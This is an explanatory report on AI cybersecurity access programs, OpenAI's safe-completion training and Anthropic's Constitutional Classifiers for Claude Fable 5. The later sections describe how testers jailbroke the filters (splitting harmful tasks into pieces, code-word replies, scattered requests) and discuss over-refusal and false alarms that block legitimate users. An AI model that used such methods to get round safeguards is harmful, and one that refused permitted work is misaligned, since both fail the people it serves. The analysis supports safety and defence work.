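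Defenders who never qualify for access can still benefit indirectly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that security companies would build Mythos 5, the successor model, into their products. Customers might receive a suggested patch but could not ask the model for an attack.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI runs a similar program, now called Daybreak Trusted Access, in which users register to unlock abilities. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms as of around the end of November 2026.

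| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
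| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorized testing, controlled research on flaws |

OpenAI's approval takes effect only when an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects, and in most products the user must also switch it on. Individuals must be at least 18, pay for a plan, pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key. OpenAI does not offer the program in every region.

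The two companies treat individuals differently. An independent researcher with Anthropic's Defense Access can use the Mythos models with fewer blocks on defensive work. OpenAI's Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models, but the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for anyone without Red approval. Individuals cannot apply for Red approval, and even organisations that have it need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model.

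### From finding to fix

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

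Anthropic scans open-source software itself, and the public can follow those results more closely. When Claude flags a possible flaw, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic or the firm sends the report privately to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. They write and release a patch, which users then have to install. Details normally stay secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Some maintainers ask to receive reports that the outside firms haven't checked.

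Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed the first public figures to a security mailing list in May. Anthropic (2026) last updated them on 2 November:

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight reported flaws by November, up from one in sixteen in May. A patch protects only people who have installed it, and Anthropic does not count installations.

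Critics count far fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, compares 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is too harsh, because the total includes every suspicion Claude raised before anyone checked it. The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings that does not match the company's dashboard. Garrity (2026) had already noticed the mismatch in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. Garrity later complained that only 15 more fixes had arrived in two months, but that figure comes from the ledger, and the dashboard showed 208 more over the same period.

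The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic PR move and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. For findings it has reported or plans to report, it publishes digital fingerprints so that outsiders can later check that it did not change the record. By November the fingerprints covered 7,349 of the 37,966 findings, so outsiders still have to trust the company about most of them.

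The main obstacle to more fixes is a shortage of people to check and repair what the model finds. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that by October the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic then launched a scanner that maintainers can run on their own projects and whose results they sort themselves.

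This moves the checking to people who were already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Garrity cites this against Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are genuine, but that rate covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Claude's severity ratings tended to be higher than maintainers'. Among findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%.

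Flaws get fixed faster when the people told about them own the code. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that was already on general sale. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies repairing their own software, which requires no volunteers or disclosure process. A somewhat weaker model used by many code owners may therefore protect more systems than a stronger one whose findings wait in a queue.

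### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic said Glasswing was meant to give defenders "a window of time" before similar models reached everyone else. Willison (2026) accepted that reasoning on the day of the launch in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

The window closed, at least partly, at the end of August. On 14 August the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, an open model that Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) placed close to the best American systems. The company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then released them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Two weeks from the announcement is 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is a little under five months, within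 the lag of four to seven months that Britain's AI Security Institute measured for earlier open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Many launch partners had a longer head start because they had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, while the organisations that joined on 2 June had at most 87 days. That day, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, but Z.ai's open release came less than three months later.

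The usual 90-day disclosure period took up much of the window. For any flaw Anthropic reported after 30 May, the 90 days had not ended when GLM-5.3's weights appeared. The 421 patches on the dashboard in early September are the best public measure of what open-source projects fixed in time, and some were in software as widely used as Linux. The partners also made their own fixes, but outsiders can't count most of them.

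Flaws that were still waiting for a patch became more dangerous once attackers could run a similar model privately. As early as June, VulnCheck asked how many of these flaws attackers would find before Anthropic reported them. Other people were certainly finding some, because maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic's report arrived. So far attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Garrity credits to Anthropic, and Garrity concludes that the danger was exaggerated. But there would also be few attacks if defenders were patching flaws before attackers got to them, so the low count doesn't show whether the danger was exaggerated.

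Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are getting faster, but it gives overloaded maintainers a third of the time they have now to fix each flaw.

### Who gets left out

In June 2026, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

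Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models that two AI companies control. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, while a smaller rival outside the program had to compete without the model. Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos 5 through partners' products helps customers, but it also makes some of them dependent on the companies Anthropic chose first.

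The best argument for starting with large firms is that their software runs nearly everywhere. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a village clinic outside Glasswing can install the patch. But this doesn't help secure the clinic's own booking system, which no partner has any reason to examine.

The same limit applies to countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, both American allies, had received access. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that the applicant could be forced to share access, so an honest hospital may be rejected because of its government. Allies have no guarantee of access either. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* points out that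 the June export controls that took Fable and Mythos offline applied to all foreign nationals.

Open-source maintainers could apply for access from the start through a separate Anthropic program, but the Cyber Verification Program did not include Mythos models until October. By then anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had presented the model as a challenge to restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools. Registered users can also lose access despite following the rules. When OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity checks, it removed access from the affected individual accounts and apologised, but those users had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

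### What delay can and cannot do

In the week of the Mythos announcement, some commentators argued that the world would not be ready for an open model with the same abilities. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objected in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that they were combining many unknowns into one sweeping policy that could leave defenders less prepared. He thought they were treating the gap between open and closed models as fixed and assuming that anyone who downloaded the weights could match the original, although running a large model well also takes computing power and tools.

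The second point is fair for amateurs, but organised criminals can rent computers, and others can build and share the tools. Lambert also wrote in Interconnects that he did not expect an open-weight Mythos in 2026. GLM-5.3 made that forecast look doubtful within months, at least for hacking. Defenders therefore could not safely plan on a longer delay, though this does not show that governments should have banned open models.

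In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that restricting the strongest model does not address most of the problem, and he wants the debate to stop focusing on how to deny attackers access. Most cybercrime, he says, does not depend on any one difficult task. A model that is merely good can help criminals with many ordinary ones, such as getting into a network, staying there and spreading to other machines. If they run an open model on their own computers, no company can watch them or cut them off.

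Saxe's argument is strongest for common crime, where attackers often succeed with old flaws left unpatched. Restriction makes more sense for attacks that need new flaws and a specialist's skill, because a few months can be enough to repair the most important software. Anthropic has begun to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Its August announcement included a $35 million fund for open-source security, but the fund provides credits for using Claude, while many maintainers need more time.

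## OpenAI's safe-completion training: teaching a model to judge its own answers

Most people use a public AI model without applying for special access, and the answers they get depend largely on how the developer trained that model to judge requests. OpenAI has changed this training twice, in December 2024 and August 2025.

### From labeled refusals to written rules

The older method is refusal training. A developer collects prompts, labels each as one to answer or one to refuse, and trains the model on examples of the right response. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), around the launch of GPT-4 in 2023 OpenAI wanted its models to refuse any prompt that asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that looked too much like such a request.

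A model trained this way never sees the rules, only examples of their results. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), this was one reason the company's models still helped with some malicious requests and refused some harmless ones. Another was that the models had to answer at once, with no time to think through hard cases.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches the model the text of the rules. The training goes like this:

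1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. It shows a model safety-related prompts together with the relevant policy. The model reasons about the policy in writing and then answers.
3. It deletes the policy from these examples but keeps the reasoning, and trains the model to imitate them. The model has to learn what the policy says, because the text is no longer there to read.
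4. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers, and a second model that can read the policy scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how to hide payments from the police, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. o1 decodes the question in its reasoning, recalls the rule about helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI also found that o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It could improve on both counts because it had the rules themselves to work from and more time to apply them.

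The choice was still mostly between answering and refusing, though, and that is a poor fit for dual-use requests.

### One question in two wordings

In their paper for OpenAI, Yuan and colleagues show the problem with a question about fireworks. They asked o3 for the current, battery, wire length and resistance needed to set off a small amount of pyrogen, an ignition material common in fireworks, from 25 metres away. The question was worded like an engineering specification, and o3 worked out the circuit and recommended parts.

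They then asked for the same values in a prompt that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". This time o3's reasoning treated the prompt as a request for instructions for an explosive or incendiary device, and it refused in one line. So o3 could quote the policy, but it was inferring intent from tone. Such a model gives a parts list to a bomb-maker who writes like an engineer and refuses a hobbyist who writes casually.

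GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the newer method, received the first wording and declined to give the numbers. It then named the fire-safety standards for professional displays, listed the figures to request from the manufacturer, and offered to set up the circuit calculation with blanks for those figures. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, presents the method with the same example.

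The example is a slightly awkward one for the paper to feature, because GPT-5 still refused. Someone who bought the igniters from a supplier can ask for the data sheet and fill in the missing details, so the refusal only means sending an email. But GPT-5 gave them less than o3 would have. The paper also doesn't include GPT-5's answer to the second wording, so the example can't show that rewording no longer changes the answer.

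### Rewarding the answer instead of guessing the motive

Safe-completion training keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment, imitation and then reinforcement, but changes what the model learns in each. In the first stage, the model now imitates three kinds of response. It answers directly if there is no material risk. If the policy restricts the content without forbidding it, the model gives high-level guidance and leaves out operational detail. If it cannot safely help even in part, it refuses, briefly says why, and suggests an alternative.

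The bigger change is in reinforcement learning. Two scoring models grade each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score *s* is 1 if the answer complies fully with OpenAI's policy and 0 if it is a severe or definite violation, with values in between for minor, borderline ones. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the answer does what the user asked. It can also be high if the answer serves the user's goals indirectly, through safe alternatives or a clear explanation of the refusal. The reward *r* is the product of the two:

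$$r = h \times s$$

The scores below are invented, but they show how this works for the fireworks question.

| Answer | Safety *s* | Helpfulness *h* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation with parts list | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with standards and a blank template | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| General answer that includes one borderline detail | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

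A bare refusal gets almost no reward, so the model learns to look for another way to help. A dangerous answer gets none, however good it is. As the last row shows, multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores lets a very helpful answer with a minor violation beat a fully compliant but less helpful one, even though OpenAI describes safety as a constraint. If the safety grader had given the answer with the violation 0.6, its reward would have been 0.54 and the refusal with a template would have won. The results therefore depend heavily on how well the graders, which are also models, score borderline cases.

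OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test used to be whether the user wanted advice on doing something illegal, and is now whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For instance, a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a procedure for stealing a car. Linder and colleagues proposed much the same for hacking requests.

A user's stated intent still matters. If a user writes "I want to blow up this building", the model should decline even to give information that the policy otherwise allows. A good excuse, however, should have much less effect than it did with o3.

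### What OpenAI measured

GPT-5 is stronger than o3 in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training. Yuan and colleagues therefore also built two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The only difference was that one version had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training.

All four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, four times each. Two-thirds of the prompts were about illegal activity. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The table compares the safe-completion model in each pair with the refusal-trained one.

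| Prompts | Matched pair, safety | Matched pair, helpfulness | GPT-5 against o3, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

GPT-5 was also more helpful than o3 on all three kinds of prompt. Its large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is mostly due to the scoring scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal that teaches the user something about safety scores 2. The safe-completion version was slightly worse on safety for malicious prompts about illegal activity, but Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably minor.

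They have some evidence for that, because they also graded how harmful the unsafe answers were, and in both pairs the safe-completion model's were less harmful. The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless questions that only looked dangerous. Of the answers graders marked unsafe, 42.7% of o3's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. On the same prompts, the two models in the matched pair were equally safe, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

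OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models and built the graders, so the ratings from outside reviewers matter more than usual. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which answer. For the two matched models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful 56% of the time and o3's more helpful 32% of the time.

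The matched pair suggests that the training mainly makes a model more helpful at roughly the same level of safety. GPT-5's larger safety gains may come more from its greater ability, although Yuan and colleagues think stronger models also learn the method better.

The method also helps more with some kinds of content than others. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the faster, non-reasoning version of GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on illegal activity, which OpenAI credits to safe completions, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. This may be because a threat has no dangerous detail that a model can leave out while still answering the rest.

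### Results from 2026

OpenAI still uses the approach, and outside researchers have since tested how well current models apply it. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts and ran them on 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each set describes one task with a harmless, an unclear and a harmful purpose, and adds four paraphrases of the unclear version.

Their main score works much like OpenAI's reward. An unsafe answer gets zero, and a safe one gets its helpfulness score. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.56 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.42. On average safety alone, it was about level with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, though it was more consistent across the three purposes.

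One finding concerns the middle option in OpenAI's safe-completion training, the high-level answer without operational detail. When models answered an ambiguous request in general terms, graders judged the answer unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% when models answered directly. Models may give general answers more often to riskier requests, so this doesn't prove that vagueness makes answers less safe. But it does show that leaving out the steps isn't enough to make an answer safe, because a general answer can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. Graders judged answers unsafe only 19% of the time when the model first turned the request into a safer task. GPT-5's fireworks answer took this approach, offering help with writing questions for a manufacturer instead of explaining how to fire the charge.

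The second is about wording. Given five versions of the same ambiguous question, models answered all five safely in only 53% of the sets. In 21% every answer was unsafe, and in the other 25% safety depended on the phrasing. A year later, models still commonly had the trouble o3 had with the two fireworks prompts.

Uppaal and colleagues also looked at why models fail. They showed each model the ambiguous prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often said that the request called for a limited answer or a refusal. It could recognise the risk but didn't reliably follow its own judgment while writing, and more knowledge of the subject won't fix that.

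The test is limited because GPT-5.4 generated the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and every exchange was a single question. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental caveats. OpenAI measured this on its own difficult prompts with the external safeguards switched off, so the improvement is in the model itself.

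### What knowledge adds, and what it can't supply

A model with detailed knowledge of a subject can identify the dangerous part of an answer. A model with less knowledge reacts to words such as "explosive" or "exploit", so it blocks the chemistry student and misses the attacker who avoids those words. The better informed model can distinguish the layout of a firing circuit, which is ordinary school physics, from the specific values someone would need to build one. It can then give the layout and withhold the values, as GPT-5 did with its blank template. This is the best argument for improving models' judgment rather than withholding whole subjects, and it gets stronger as models learn more.

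But more knowledge of chemistry doesn't help a model identify who is asking. Safe-completion training teaches the model to give the same limited answer to a security analyst and a criminal who ask the same malware question. This makes lying less useful, but the answer often leaves out the detail an honest expert needs.

OpenAI has worked around this by using information from outside the conversation. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer risky dual-use requests and offered it only to vetted users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. In both cases, the company supplies a fact about the user, and the model's understanding of the request stays the same. Without such facts, a company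 worried about attackers tends to block more. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, but concedes that they could get in the way of harmless users, who could retry on a weaker model.

A model also has no access to what the same person asked elsewhere. Suppose a harmful project depends on six pieces of information, each of which students, engineers or office workers ask for every day. A model that receives one request at a time would be right to answer each one, but the combined answers can help someone do serious harm. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests AI agents on this weakness with 253 harmful tasks, each split into about six parts.

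Better training on single answers doesn't solve this. In safe-completion training, the graders score one prompt and one final answer at a time. A stricter judge could refuse all six pieces, but then it would also refuse everyone who wants only one of them. Looking across messages and conversations helps. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about violence and self-harm in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and it combines safety signals from several conversations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives another reason to watch the whole sequence. An agent working through a split task often does something harmful, such as collecting passwords, several steps before the end, so a monitor may get an earlier chance to intervene.

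Looking at requests over a longer period reduces privacy, because the company has to keep and connect records of what people ask. It also covers only requests that reach the company's own servers. If someone asks for some of the pieces on a rival service, or from a model on their own computer, nobody has the full record.

### A judge for people who run open models

People who run open models have no such company behind them, but they can run their own model to judge content. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that label content as allowed or not. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as gpt-oss models trained further for this task. They have about 120 billion and about 20 billion parameters, and the licence lets anyone use and modify them.

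An ordinary classifier learns a policy from thousands of labeled examples, and changing the policy means training it again. gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads the policy along with the content each time, much as o1 learned to reason from written rules. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write a policy with one's own definitions and thresholds. For example, a security firm could allow malware analysis but flag requests to attack a named company, while a school could flag both. The model can check users' messages, a model's answers or whole chats. It also shows its reasoning, so the firm can see why it flagged something and correct the policy without retraining the model.

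OpenAI recommends it when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when a developer has too few examples to train a good one, and when explaining a decision matters more than speed. On OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, the larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. A free model that slightly beats GPT-5 at this is useful to a small company, but with such modest accuracy, the company would want a person to check important decisions.

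Hospitals and schools that run an open model want to prevent misuse but often lack the staff to build a filter, so a ready-made judge is useful to them. Users can't switch off the judge if someone else runs the system, as when a student uses a chatbot on the school's server. In that setting, an open model can have much the same protection as a closed one.

None of this stops a person who downloads a model to misuse it. Someone who wants help writing malware can run the model without gpt-oss-safeguard, or give gpt-oss-safeguard a policy that permits malware.

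## Claude Fable 5: screening every request to a public model

A company that hosts a model can run a filter beside it that users can't turn off. Anthropic relies on such filters for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. It gives Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted users because of its hacking ability. The case for letting the public use Fable 5 therefore depends on how well the filters work. Three days after the release, the US government acted on a report that researchers had bypassed them.

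### From written rules to a score

The filters are classifiers, which need many labelled examples to learn from. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic generates these examples from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what a model may and may not help with. Under the rules for chemical weapons, for instance, a model may explain high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals, but may not help anyone acquire, purify or mass-produce restricted chemicals.

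A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes questions and answers on each topic in the list. Software then translates and paraphrases them and wraps them in known jailbreaks, so that the training data includes the same content in many forms. Another model generates new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless requests collected from contractors and trains the classifiers on the whole set. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate fresh examples. The harmless topics need as much care as the harmful ones, because a classifier trained on chemistry only in the context of weapons will block many harmless chemistry questions, including homework.

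In the 2025 system, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer while the model was still writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would turn out harmful. The system cut the answer off at token *k* if that estimate passed a threshold θ:

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid t_1, \dots, t_k) > \theta$$

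Someone has to choose the threshold θ, and a lower one stops more attackers but also more chemistry students. Anthropic made this kind of choice when it widened the "safety margin" for Fable 5.

### What testers managed to break

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because an amateur trying to make a chemical weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so getting one answer would not help much.

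Anthropic estimates that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get ten questions answered. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One participant seemed to have done it, but the cause was a bug in the software around the classifier, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype refused too many legitimate requests for everyday use, so Anthropic built a more practical version and ran automated tests on it. That version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that it had not seen in training, while the same model without classifiers refused 14%. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours therefore apply to the prototype, not to the version with the low refusal rate, which is easy to miss in the paper's summary. Anthropic's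 *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

Separate classifiers read the prompt and the answer, and attackers had found ways to make each look harmless on its own. They could scatter a request through ordinary text or have the model reply in code words. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the question. It worked better but took 50% more compute to run.

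To bring the cost down, they put a very cheap check in front. While a model writes, it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. A "linear probe" multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes almost no extra computing because the activations already exist. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single alarming word would not set it off. If the score is high, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

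$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm only leads to a second check by the larger classifier. On real traffic, it sent that classifier about 5.5% of exchanges.

Testers tried to jailbreak each version into answering eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counts as high-risk in the table if the model answered more than five of the questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would.

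| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and nobody got the system to answer all eight questions. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

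The new system clearly costs less, but its gain in robustness is harder to judge. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one is encouraging but not conclusive. Most of the testers were bounty hunters, and when specialists with automated tools attacked the version in the third row, they found universal jailbreaks, though it took substantial effort.

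Anthropic also advertises a fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the old design's rate was only 0.073% in the side-by-side comparison, so most of that fall did not come from the new architecture.

A jailbreak that gets past the filter can also leave the attacker with a model that is much worse at chemistry. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguising methods on Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of PhD-level science fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Other methods may reduce performance less, and the researchers expect attackers to look for them.

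### Why most blocks can still be mistakes

Malicious requests may be even rarer than the 0.05% of traffic that is refused. In an invented example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and the classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones. The table shows the results at two false-alarm rates, the share of legitimate requests that the classifier wrongly flags.

| False-alarm rate | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Blocks that are right |
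|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | about 1 in 54 |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | about 1 in 6 |

In general, if a share π of requests is malicious, the classifier catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of blocks that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

When π is tiny, *f* matters most. Catching all 100 malicious requests instead of 95 would barely change the last column, while cutting false alarms tenfold would make a blocked request about nine times as likely to be malicious.

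If a company closed an account after every flag, then at the higher false-alarm rate it would ban about 53 innocent users for each attacker. Handing the request to a weaker model does much less harm when the flag is wrong. Several flags on one account are stronger evidence of an attack than one flag, but not by as much as one might hope, because the same people, such as toxicologists, set off false alarms repeatedly. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did, so an average over all users understates how often scientists are wrongly flagged.

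### What Fable 5 blocked at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable's safeguards. According to SC Media, Anthropic called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult", though not impossible, in the model card (the technical document that accompanies a release).

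Classifiers check every request to Fable 5. When they block one, the user usually gets an answer from a less capable model, which was initially Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic said at launch that it happened in under 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above because a session can contain many requests, but far more people would have noticed these classifiers.

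For computer security, Anthropic published the intended boundaries in July:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Practice break-ins, writing attack code, finding flaws that other public models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
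| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, taking malware apart | Allow, and treat any block as a probable error |

The malware analyst's question about persistence is hard to classify because taking malware apart is benign, but persistence is on the high-risk list. The classifier has to determine whether the user wants to understand someone else's mechanism or build a new one, and a single sentence may not be enough to tell which.

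Anthropic at first made no such distinctions in biology. It blocked almost every biology question, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results, because it had found in tests that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. The company reasoned that it would otherwise have to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

Anthropic initially used hidden safeguards for requests about developing advanced AI models. Willison quotes its explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be sturdier and takes longer to build, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic soon decided this was "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallbacks visible. Users cannot report a mistake if they don't know a safeguard was triggered.

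Anthropic also required that all Fable traffic be kept for 30 days so that it could find jailbreaks the classifiers had missed. It admitted that this caused real problems with customers, some of whom had contracts under which it stored nothing. In November it opened a public test of a tool for those customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the tool as spotting misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

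### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running.

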